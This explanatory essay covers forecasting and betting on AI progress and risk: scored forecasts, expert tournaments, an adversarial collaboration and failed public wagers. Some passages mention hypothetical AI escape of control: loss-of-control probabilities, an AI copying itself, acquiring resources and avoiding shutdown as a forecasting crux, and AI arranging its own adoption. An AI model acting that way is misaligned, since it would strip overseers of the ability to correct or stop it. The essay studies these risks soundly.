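Self-grading does not always produce a flattering score. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Comparing its 48 per cent rate of full hits with Marcus's 94 per cent means little, because without probabilities a reader has to guess how ambitious each forecast was. Getting half of one's forecasts right is an extraordinary result if each event had a one-in-ten chance, whereas anyone can be right every time by predicting that the sun will rise.

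### Forecasts that state a probability

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 talks about takeoff speed, entered numerical forecasts for 2025 in a public survey run by the forecasting group Sage. She later reported that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Her starting figure may explain part of the error. A friend told her that revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, and applying her growth rate to that base gives about $24 billion.

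For 2026 she gave medians with ranges, such as $110 billion in annualised December revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 20 per cent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance of more than $300 billion. She also listed five tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, that she was about 80 per cent sure AI could do by the end of the year, so she said she expected to be right about four. If AI can do only one, her 80 per cent was too high, even though she never called any of them certain.

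Cotra added four more extreme possibilities for 2026. She gave 10 per cent to the near-complete automation of AI research, 5 per cent to AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, 2.5 per cent to AI that could survive without people and 0.5 per cent to an unrecoverable loss of control. She published these partly because some people treat worried researchers as if they all predicted imminent doom. A year in which none of these happened would not discredit her forecasts. It would also be almost no evidence about the danger, since it would favour someone who gave loss of control no chance over Cotra by only 1.005 to 1, or less than a hundredth of a bit.

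Some forecasts are hard to resolve even when they include a number. Cotra's test for automated research is whether the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25 per cent if it fired all its technical staff. No company will run that experiment, so someone will have to estimate the answer.

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) contains more than 30 forecasts, nearly all with a stated probability and many with detailed resolution criteria. Ren and Khoja expect AI to surpass people at almost all intellectual work within a few years, and they think humans may not survive long afterward. Sixteen of the forecasts resolve by the end of 2028. Their probabilities add up to 11.3, so Ren and Khoja should expect about eleven to come true. Only three or four successes would suggest serious overconfidence, but most of the sixteen depend on AI progress, so one general slowdown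 could make many of them fail together.

Some of Ren and Khoja's questions match the terms of bets that others have made or tried to make. They give 85 per cent to AI writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases by the end of 2027, which is one of the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet. They give 75 per cent to world output doubling within some four-year period before the end of 2040, which would require the explosive growth that Christiano described in 2018. If an economist gave such a doubling a hypothetical 5 per cent, the doubling would favour Ren and Khoja by 15 to 1 if it happened, and the economist would be favoured by 3.8 to 1 if it did not. The outcome would provide about four bits of evidence in the first case and about two in the second.

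Their last question is whether historians will agree by 2060 that, between 2025 and 2055, humanity faced a more than 33 per cent risk of a catastrophe killing over 95 per cent of the people alive in 2025. A pessimist could be right about this and live to see the question resolved, unlike with a bet on extinction. Historians might find evidence of near misses, as they have for nuclear war. But they may never reach a consensus, and people who survived thirty dangerous years may underrate the danger because they survived it.

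Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. The two forecasts don't have to go together, because people who expect the same benchmark gains can disagree about how much those gains indicate about human-level AI. Epoch AI names this disagreement as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Barnett and Besiroglu helped to found.

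### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has mostly avoided publishing forecasts in this form. In May 2022, six months after Yudkowsky's talks with Christiano, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky was claiming credit for a forecasting record he did not have. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares him to a financial pundit who constantly warns of a recession, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

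The post set four conditions for a record that deserves prestige. The forecaster must register predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck or selective quotation. AI 2027 meets the first condition and part of the second. Ren and Khoja's list comes close to meeting all four, although most of its results are still years away.

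Yudkowsky defended his record by pointing to his judgement on large questions. He said he had recognised the importance of AGI early, and that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson over whether one AI could rapidly improve itself had fit his views better than Hanson's. He also praised people whose bold bets on a technology had succeeded, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who believed deep learning could master Go. He thought Christiano could build a similar reputation without an opponent by making a bold prediction about the next five years.

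Other defenders objected to the standard. They said it was unfair to single out Yudkowsky, because hardly anyone in AI research has a scored record. One reader cited Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made poor arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Both facts help people decide how far to trust Pauling, though neither is a probability that can be scored.

Jotto999 could also be accused of inconsistency for promoting Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which used old writings to argue that Yudkowsky's record was poor. Those writings were no easier to score than the successes Yudkowsky claimed. Garfinkel later explained that his examples came from old papers, blog posts and mailing lists he had read a few years earlier, so that readers could judge whether the examples were representative.

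Unscored judgements can be evidence, as the critics of the four conditions say, and Yudkowsky did take AGI seriously long before most researchers. But the complaint was about claiming the authority of a tested forecaster, and his examples do not justify that claim. He chose them after the fact, and nobody knows how many other bold claims he would have counted if they had come true. Christiano made the same argument in 2021, saying that a person who cites past surprises as proof of a better method should use it to predict new ones.

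### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Optimists and pessimists are hard to compare when each forecaster chooses their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute gave both the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

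The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams, and then in mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other. Nobody staked their own money, but the organisers offered rewards. They could reward accuracy for events due within a few years. They could not do this for events in 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. This gave people a reason to understand the other side's thinking, though it did not directly reward being right about extinction. The organisers also rewarded good written explanations.

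The median forecasts for AI were far apart.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat in the tournament, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Part of the gap may exist because people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a tested record of forecasting events 78 years away.

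If people survive to 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' forecasts by only 1.03 to 1. The organisers therefore included questions that would resolve sooner, hoping that accuracy on those would show which group to trust about the distant ones.

### The accuracy check of 2025

The institute scored the near-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. For an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent, so that result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, or 1.9 bits.

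This gives some support to the more worried group's view of how fast AI is advancing, but not to their view of how dangerous it is, because the institute found no meaningful relationship between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

The institute asked 169 people the same questions and found no sign that being right about the near future goes with a particular view of the distant one. A bet between two people could not have shown this, though if a pessimist beats an optimist over an Olympiad medal, spectators will be tempted to trust the pessimist about extinction as well. But the comparison covers only about three years, and a few rapid advances in AI account for most of the surprises, so a longer record could still reveal a connection.

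### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why the gap had persisted despite so much argument. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The participants read each other's arguments, debated them, and proposed questions whose answers might change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

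The concerned group and the sceptics forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. By the end, each group could describe the other's reasoning, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the gap.

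The organisers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. For each candidate question, participants estimated the probability of each answer and the probability of catastrophe given that answer. The best near-term crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides' estimates of catastrophe.

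The arithmetic of belief explains why even a good question does so little. Suppose that a concerned forecaster puts catastrophe at 20 per cent and gives METR an even chance of finding this ability. A positive finding would raise her estimate to 30 per cent and a negative one would lower it to 10. The average of the two is 20, as it must be if her beliefs are consistent, because she would otherwise have changed her estimate already. Suppose that a sceptic puts catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and the finding at 10 per cent, and would move to 0.3 per cent if it came and 0.1 per cent if it did not. (Apart from the two starting estimates, these figures are invented.)

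| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| METR finds the ability | 30% | 0.3% | 29.7 |
| METR does not find it | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 |

The concerned forecaster's probabilities give an average gap of 19.8 points after the answer is known, almost the same as now. The sceptic's probabilities give 11.9, because he thinks the reassuring answer is much more likely and expects it to lower her estimate. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other's to move towards it. A question can narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about its answer and at least one of them would change their mind a good deal on hearing it.

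Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for such questions in 2021, but they had no measure of how much an answer would matter. Someone who bets on a milestone does not say what they would conclude about human survival if they lost. The collaboration did ask about this, and the small figure for the best question means that even a perfectly worded bet on AI's abilities before 2030 would leave most of the dispute about catastrophe unresolved.

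The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe decline in human population or well-being in that time, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore concerns how quickly AI could overwhelm human institutions. The sceptics expected people to have more time to notice problems and respond. The organisers also found deeper differences in outlook that a bet resolving in 2030 can hardly test, such as how much evidence a person needs before accepting that something unprecedented will happen.

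With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants could move a median considerably. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results describe opposing camps and not experts in general.

### The 2026 expert panel

A larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same experts repeatedly. In 2025 the panel forecast that by 2030 AI's share of American electricity use would rise from 1 to 7 per cent, and the share of work hours involving AI help from 2 to 18 per cent, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

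The panel answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026, and the institute reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The questions defined AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

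The dates are much later than those of the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to automate coding within a few years. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since an AI could take over programming and research long before it outperformed the best lawyers, teachers and managers. The panel may also be adjusting its forecasts too slowly. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The tournament's participants made the same error in 2022.

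Repeated surveys can show whether people correct such errors. A bet's odds are fixed when it is made, so Moll's stake puts a bound on what he believed at the time but won't show whether he has changed his mind by 2033. A panellist who gives a new forecast every few months leaves a record of which events changed their mind and by how much. The weakness of the AGI question is that the panellists themselves will decide by majority whether AGI has arrived. They are therefore forecasting their own future opinion, and a group that was slow to expect AGI may also be slow to recognise it.

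## Why most proposed bets never formed

A bet, unlike a published forecast, needs an opponent. Many people who publicly offered to bet on AI got no reply, or negotiated and then gave up. Onlookers often conclude that whoever refused did not believe their own claims.

### Offers without a taker

Gary Marcus made the two largest offers, both to Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, with the outcome decided by the five tests Marcus had compiled with Ernest Davis. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other experts soon raised the pool to $500,000. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on his website, next to an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. On 3 June 2022, three days after the first offer, Wadhwa and Marcus reported that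 they had not heard from Musk.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again on X, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus then put the offer to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk, who would almost certainly have lost the bet, does not seem to have answered this offer either.

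In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the American economy within three years. A bet, he wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, was "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". He set 17 conditions for 14 February 2029 and would lose if any one of them failed. The full list appears on a play-money market, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and includes these:

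- unemployment is no higher than 18 per cent;
- real GDP is between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its level in February 2026;
- labour productivity has not grown by more than 8 per cent in any year;
- the S&P 500 share index is between 60 per cent below and 225 per cent above its starting level;
- no occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lost half its jobs.

Alexander objected to a three-year bet and proposed ten years, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer. The two had not agreed by the time of the summary. It gives only deBoer's side and contains at least one error, because it dates an unemployment rate of 15 per cent to the 2008 financial crisis instead of the 2020 pandemic.

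Greg Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 on extinction and said that, at worst, he could sell a rental house to pay. After his €10,000 bet with Vasco Grilo in 2024, he was discussing bets of similar size with a couple of other people. His known bets since then were for $5,000 and $250.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to work out a bet on existential risk with Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Turner later complained that the attempt had failed, but he did not describe the terms they had discussed.

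### Finding an event and writing the terms

Turner thought pessimists like Yudkowsky had nothing to bet on because their theory either made the same short-term predictions as everyone else's or supported only loose claims about how predictable progress would be. He contrasted this with his own theory of how AI systems acquire values, which he had abandoned at once when some data seemed to contradict it and took up again only when he realised he had read the data backwards.

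A defender of Yudkowsky repeated his argument that the endpoint of AI progress is easier to predict than the path. He added that in 2021 Yudkowsky had been willing to bet against a long list of Christiano's forecasts. Turner gave Yudkowsky no credit for this because only Christiano would have had to make specific forecasts. Neither reply shows whether Soares and Turner disagreed about any near-term event. If they did not, they had nothing to bet on, even if both were willing.

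DeBoer and Alexander had near-term events to bet on, but deBoer found it hard to set the limits in the terms. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes him as choosing economic data because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable". In a comment under Kling's post, a writer who is evidently deBoer explained that many people thought an unemployment limit of 18 per cent was absurdly high, but the pandemic had pushed the rate to 15 per cent and he did not want to lose because of another disaster unrelated to AI.

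He set wide limits to protect himself against disasters, but lost much of that protection by requiring all 17 conditions to hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 97 per cent chance of holding, he would win only 60 per cent of the time. Kling gave him about a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the Manifold market stood at 61 per cent.

Much of deBoer's risk came from the condition about jobs. He did not say whether an "occupational category" meant one of the couple of dozen broad groups the BLS uses or one of its hundreds of narrow occupations. Kling warned that some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, and a Manifold trader suggested interpreters and translators as a candidate. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. If there were 800 narrow occupations and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half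 its jobs in three years, the chance that at least one did so would be 55 per cent. With 22 broad groups at the same risk, it would be about 2 per cent.

One Manifold user attacked the terms at length, and another told him to bet. He refused because he thought neither result would mean much. Economic growth just inside deBoer's limits would be extraordinary for a rich country, yet it would count as a win for the sceptic. Alexander could win if one occupation collapsed, even if the rest of the economy carried on as usual. This is a good reason to refuse, and it is unrelated to the user's confidence.

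That same month, a viral essay alarmed investors by imagining the United States in June 2028 with unemployment at 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 down 38 per cent. Zvi discusses it in *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*. The limits in deBoer's bet were so wide that neither figure would make him lose.

Even on a simpler question, bettors have to decide what counts as an answer. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users called Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) explain that most definitions of a crash could be met by something other than a crash. They settled on three revenue conditions, and Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 that at least two would be met by the end of 2026. One condition was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be below $8.5 billion in some quarter. By the summer of 2026 the company's total revenue had reached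 $96 billion a quarter, so it could have fallen by four-fifths without meeting that condition. Remmelt could therefore lose the bet even if there were a severe crash.

For a busy person, the time spent negotiating a bet may be worth more than the prize. Caplan and Karnofsky spent about a month writing the terms of a bet with total stakes of $6,000. The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* agreed within two days on stakes totalling $300,000, partly because both sides accepted a single official statistic.

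### Money, time and reputation

If both bettors deposit their stakes, a long bet also costs them whatever they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose two people each put $5,000 into an account that pays no interest, and the winner takes the $10,000 after ten years. Each could have invested the money at 5 per cent and had $8,144 instead, so each needs to think they have at least an 81 per cent chance of winning. For a three-year bet, the figure is 58 per cent. Alexander's proposed ten years is therefore much less attractive than deBoer's three for anyone who has to set the money aside.

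An account that earns a normal return would solve the problem. Leaving the money with the bettors, as Moll's group did, would also solve it, but then each has to trust the other to pay. Colbourn ran into this difficulty with his larger offers. Someone might reasonably trust him with $250 but not with $250,000, and he admitted that he could not expect strangers to take his word that he would pay.

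For Musk, by contrast, the money on offer was too small to matter. Wadhwa and Marcus conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" for him. To someone with $200 billion, it is like 25 cents to someone with $100,000, and even $10 million is like $5. They wanted Musk to stand by his claims in public, but accepting the bet would have given his critics publicity and risked embarrassing him, with almost nothing in return.

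Even when the stake is tiny, the embarrassment of losing a bet can matter more to the bettor than the money. Around 2013 Tyler Cowen bet Caplan that American unemployment would not fall below 5 per cent in the next twenty years. Cowen would pay $10 if he lost and receive $1 if he won. The rate fell to 4.9 per cent in January 2016. In a post on Econlib (2016), Caplan praised Cowen's courage for betting but added that "his extreme confidence was extremely out of place", and explained what he thought had gone wrong in Cowen's thinking.

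Cowen complained that a bet like this ends up being about "the relative status of the people in question", according to a reader who quotes him under a follow-up post by Caplan (2016). Another reader would have taken the complaint more seriously if Cowen had made it before he lost. The complaint came late but was accurate, since Caplan's verdict on Cowen's judgement is still online ten years later, while few people would remember a $10 payment.

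A bettor can factor reputation into the odds. Suppose a well-known writer stakes $5,000 at even odds, would pay $50,000 to avoid the ridicule of losing, and values the praise for winning at $5,000. Losing would be equivalent to losing $55,000 and winning to gaining $10,000, so the break-even probability is about 85 per cent. The writer could be 80 per cent sure of winning and still sensibly refuse the bet. An unknown opponent with only the stake to win or lose would break even at 50 per cent.

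### Suspicion of anyone eager to bet

Eagerness to bet can arouse suspicion, because the eager person may know something that the other doesn't. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that, under certain assumptions, private information alone can never create a bet that everyone involved openly wants to make. This result is known as the no-trade theorem.

Suppose Ann and Ben both start by giving an event a 50 per cent chance. Each then reads a different confidential report that has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Ann's report predicts the event, so she moves to 70 per cent. Ben's predicts the opposite, so he moves to 30. Each now expects to gain from a bet at even odds. But when Ann offers one, Ben can work out what her report predicted. The two reports cancel out, so he returns to 50 per cent and no longer expects to gain. If he still seemed keen to bet, Ann would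 realise that his report contradicted hers, and she would return to 50 per cent too.

The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- The two people began with the same beliefs and agree on how to interpret evidence.
- Both are rational, and each knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
- Both are openly willing to accept the bet, so each can learn from the other's willingness.
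- Neither likes risk for its own sake or has any reason to trade apart from the new information, such as a wish for insurance, amusement or publicity.

People who argue about AI seldom meet the first or last of these conditions. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration still interpreted the same evidence differently after eight weeks of argument, and the theorem doesn't rule out bets between people who disagree in that way. Colbourn also wanted publicity for his cause. The theorem therefore can't be the general explanation for why so few bets form.

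People are wary of betting when the other side might have private knowledge. Barnett and Besiroglu should have been wary of the strangers who accepted their milestones, and anyone eager to take deBoer's offer might have been eager because they had noticed the condition about jobs.

### What a refusal reveals

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take their bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "off-the-cuff hunches". But a refusal is only weak evidence of insincerity if nearly everyone refuses such offers, sincere or not. As an invented example, suppose that 95 per cent of celebrities who believed their own forecasts would ignore the offer, as would 99 per cent of those who did not. A refusal would then favour insincerity by only 1.04 to 1, while an acceptance would favour sincerity by 5 to 1.

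Musk's silence in 2022 looks even less informative given what forecasters thought later. In January 2025 they gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would pass more than two of the five tests before 2030, which is roughly what Musk needed to win. On those odds, and assuming an even-money bet, he had turned down an expected profit of about $460,000. Forecasters in 2022 would have given him a lower chance, but it would still be strange to treat his refusal of a bet that later looked so favourable as a sign that he secretly expected to lose.

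DeBoer drew a similar conclusion about Alexander. TBPN Digest reports that deBoer saw the proposed ten-year period as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The extravagant claim, which he attributed to Dario Amodei, was that AI would destroy half of all jobs within a couple of years. Anyone who believed that should be confident that unemployment would reach 18 per cent. But Alexander's own forecasts were less extreme.

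Alexander later set out his estimates in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25 per cent chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than three years after it becomes able to. If the two are independent, the chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030, almost two years after deBoer's deadline, is about 6 per cent. The possibility that AI arrives later but spreads faster would add a little to that. Alexander thinks regulation is a strong reason to expect a longer delay, though a superintelligent AI might shorten it by arranging its own adoption.

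On these figures, ten years was an honest counter-offer. Alexander needed only one of deBoer's conditions to fail, so he could have won without any general upheaval, but the Manifold price implied that his chance of winning was just 39 per cent. At even odds, he would have expected to lose $1,100. Kling thought deBoer would probably win over three years, but that many or all of deBoer's conditions would fail within six or eight. However, Alexander published his figures four months after the offer, so they can't prove what he believed in February. He does have a history of betting on AI, including a $100 wager with Vitor.

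Refusing a bet is stronger evidence of insincerity if the refuser claims to be nearly certain, the terms match the claim exactly, and the other side will accept the refuser's own odds. Neither offer came close to meeting all three conditions. Alexander had not claimed near certainty about the next three years, and Musk had described his 2024 forecast as a guess.

### Why pessimists don't borrow heavily

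Other tests of sincerity do not require a betting opponent. In a postscript to his bet with Colbourn, Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thought they obviously would if they took their pessimism seriously. A reader agreed and wondered why pessimists were not also betting Caplan far more money.

Caplan's argument works only if the borrower thinks doom is likely to come before the loan falls due. Consider someone who has the same income now and in T years, gets the same benefit from a dollar at either date, and can borrow at a real interest rate i. Borrowing a dollar costs (1 + i)^T dollars later, but only if the world survives. If p is the chance of doom before repayment, the person should borrow when

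(1 − p) · (1 + i)^T < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(1 + i)^T.

| Real interest rate | Doom needed to justify a 5-year loan | Doom needed to justify a 10-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 18% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 8% | 32% | 54% |
| 15% | 50% | 75% |

Many people whom Caplan would call pessimists are below these thresholds. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration gave a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, but spread over the rest of the century. Someone with that view should keep saving for old age, because they will most likely reach it. Caplan has a stronger case against anyone who gives a 90 per cent chance of doom within five years and still pays into a pension. At 8 per cent interest, that person should borrow, even if they would enjoy the money no more now than later.

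Even that person should borrow much less than they can, because the less money they have left after repayment, the more each remaining dollar matters. Suppose someone has an income of $50,000 in each of two years a decade apart, and a dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much. With a 90 per cent chance of doom between the two years and interest at 8 per cent, this person should borrow about $16,500. If the world survives, they will owe $35,600 and have $14,400 left to live on. If they borrowed more, the extra spending now would not make up for the 10 per cent chance of being even poorer later.

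Lenders also limit how much a pessimist can borrow. Banks base loans on income and collateral, and some pessimists, like Colbourn, have no stable income. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* suggested that he borrow against his home equity. That option supports Caplan to some extent, since a homeowner with good credit can't claim that nobody will lend to them.

But Caplan also assumes that people who expect the world to end want to spend more on themselves. Colbourn gave his borrowed €10,000 to PauseAI because he hoped to prevent the catastrophe. People like him show their sincerity by how they use their money and working life. Running up debt for holidays would be poor evidence of concern about extinction, and could make it harder to keep working to prevent it.

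### Shorting shares and bonds

Cowen has challenged pessimists by asking, "why don't you short the market?" Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. This avoids most of the obstacles to personal bets, because a short seller doesn't need to write resolution criteria, find a willing opponent or lose in public. Cowen's complaint about status doesn't apply to his own test, since short sellers can lose privately.

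Timing is the main difficulty. If people die without warning, share prices won't fall first, so the short seller never collects. If AI first makes companies more profitable, prices rise and the short seller loses money. Someone who sells $10,000 of borrowed shares and sees their price double must find another $10,000 to cover the loss. They could go broke shortly before the disaster they predicted. The trade pays only if investors become frightened, or the economy suffers, early enough for the short seller to buy the shares back and use the profit.

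A pessimist may not even think shares are overpriced. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate podcast about AI doom, discussed Cowen's question with the journalist Robert Wright in October 2026. One segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* is titled "Liron's Doomer DCF Yields a 20x P/E". Discounted cash flow (DCF) values a company by adding up its future profits after reducing each for delay and risk. P/E is the ratio of share price to yearly earnings per share.

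A pessimist could value a share at 20 times a year's earnings. Suppose, for example, that investors want a return of 7 per cent a year, doom has a 5 per cent chance each year, and AI makes profits grow by 7 per cent a year until doom happens. If companies pay out all their profits, a share is worth about 1/(0.07 + 0.05 − 0.07), or 20 times earnings. Without the risk of doom, it would be worth far more. But if the market price is also 20 times earnings, a pessimist with these beliefs has no reason to short the share.

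Pessimists also answer that markets can be wrong about AI, and the essay about 2028 gives them some support. Bloomberg partly blamed it for a fall in share prices, and Zvi Mowshowitz joked that the theory of efficient markets must be false. If prices had already reflected everything investors could know about AI, a work of fiction should not have moved them. But a single fall with several possible causes is weak evidence. The fall also supports Cowen's argument, because it suggests that fear of AI can lower share prices while people who bet on a fall are still alive to collect.

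Interest rates are a harder test for the pessimist. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates would rise if markets expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would be good or bad. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. When fewer people save and more want to borrow, lenders can charge more. Yields on long-term inflation-protected bonds were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within the next few decades.

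In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly risk of death from a catastrophe, and the growth they expect in their spending. With 1 per cent for impatience and 2 per cent for growth, the rate is 3 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent yearly risk of doom raises it to 8, and replacing ordinary growth with an AI boom of 10 per cent a year raises it to 11. (The figures are invented, and the model gives a larger effect for growth if people care more about avoiding low spending.)

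The argument is about what investors in general believe, so low rates can't show that any particular pessimist is insincere. Most savers may not have thought about AI, and the pessimists have too little money to move the price of government bonds. But if the pessimists are right and the market will eventually agree, they can profit by shorting long-term bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses 44 per cent of its value if its yield rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Unlike a bet against shares, this bet can pay off in an AI boom as well as in a panic. Shapira seems to have found the interest-rate argument harder to answer, since he called his segment on it "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

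Interest rates could also rise because technology companies were borrowing to build data centres, so a profit on the trade would not prove that investors had come to fear extinction. The short seller still has to collect before the catastrophe. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that ordinary life may continue until a sudden end has no reason to expect bond prices to fall in time. People who expect several years of visible upheaval first do have a reason, so Cowen's question is fair to ask those who have spare savings and have never considered the trade.
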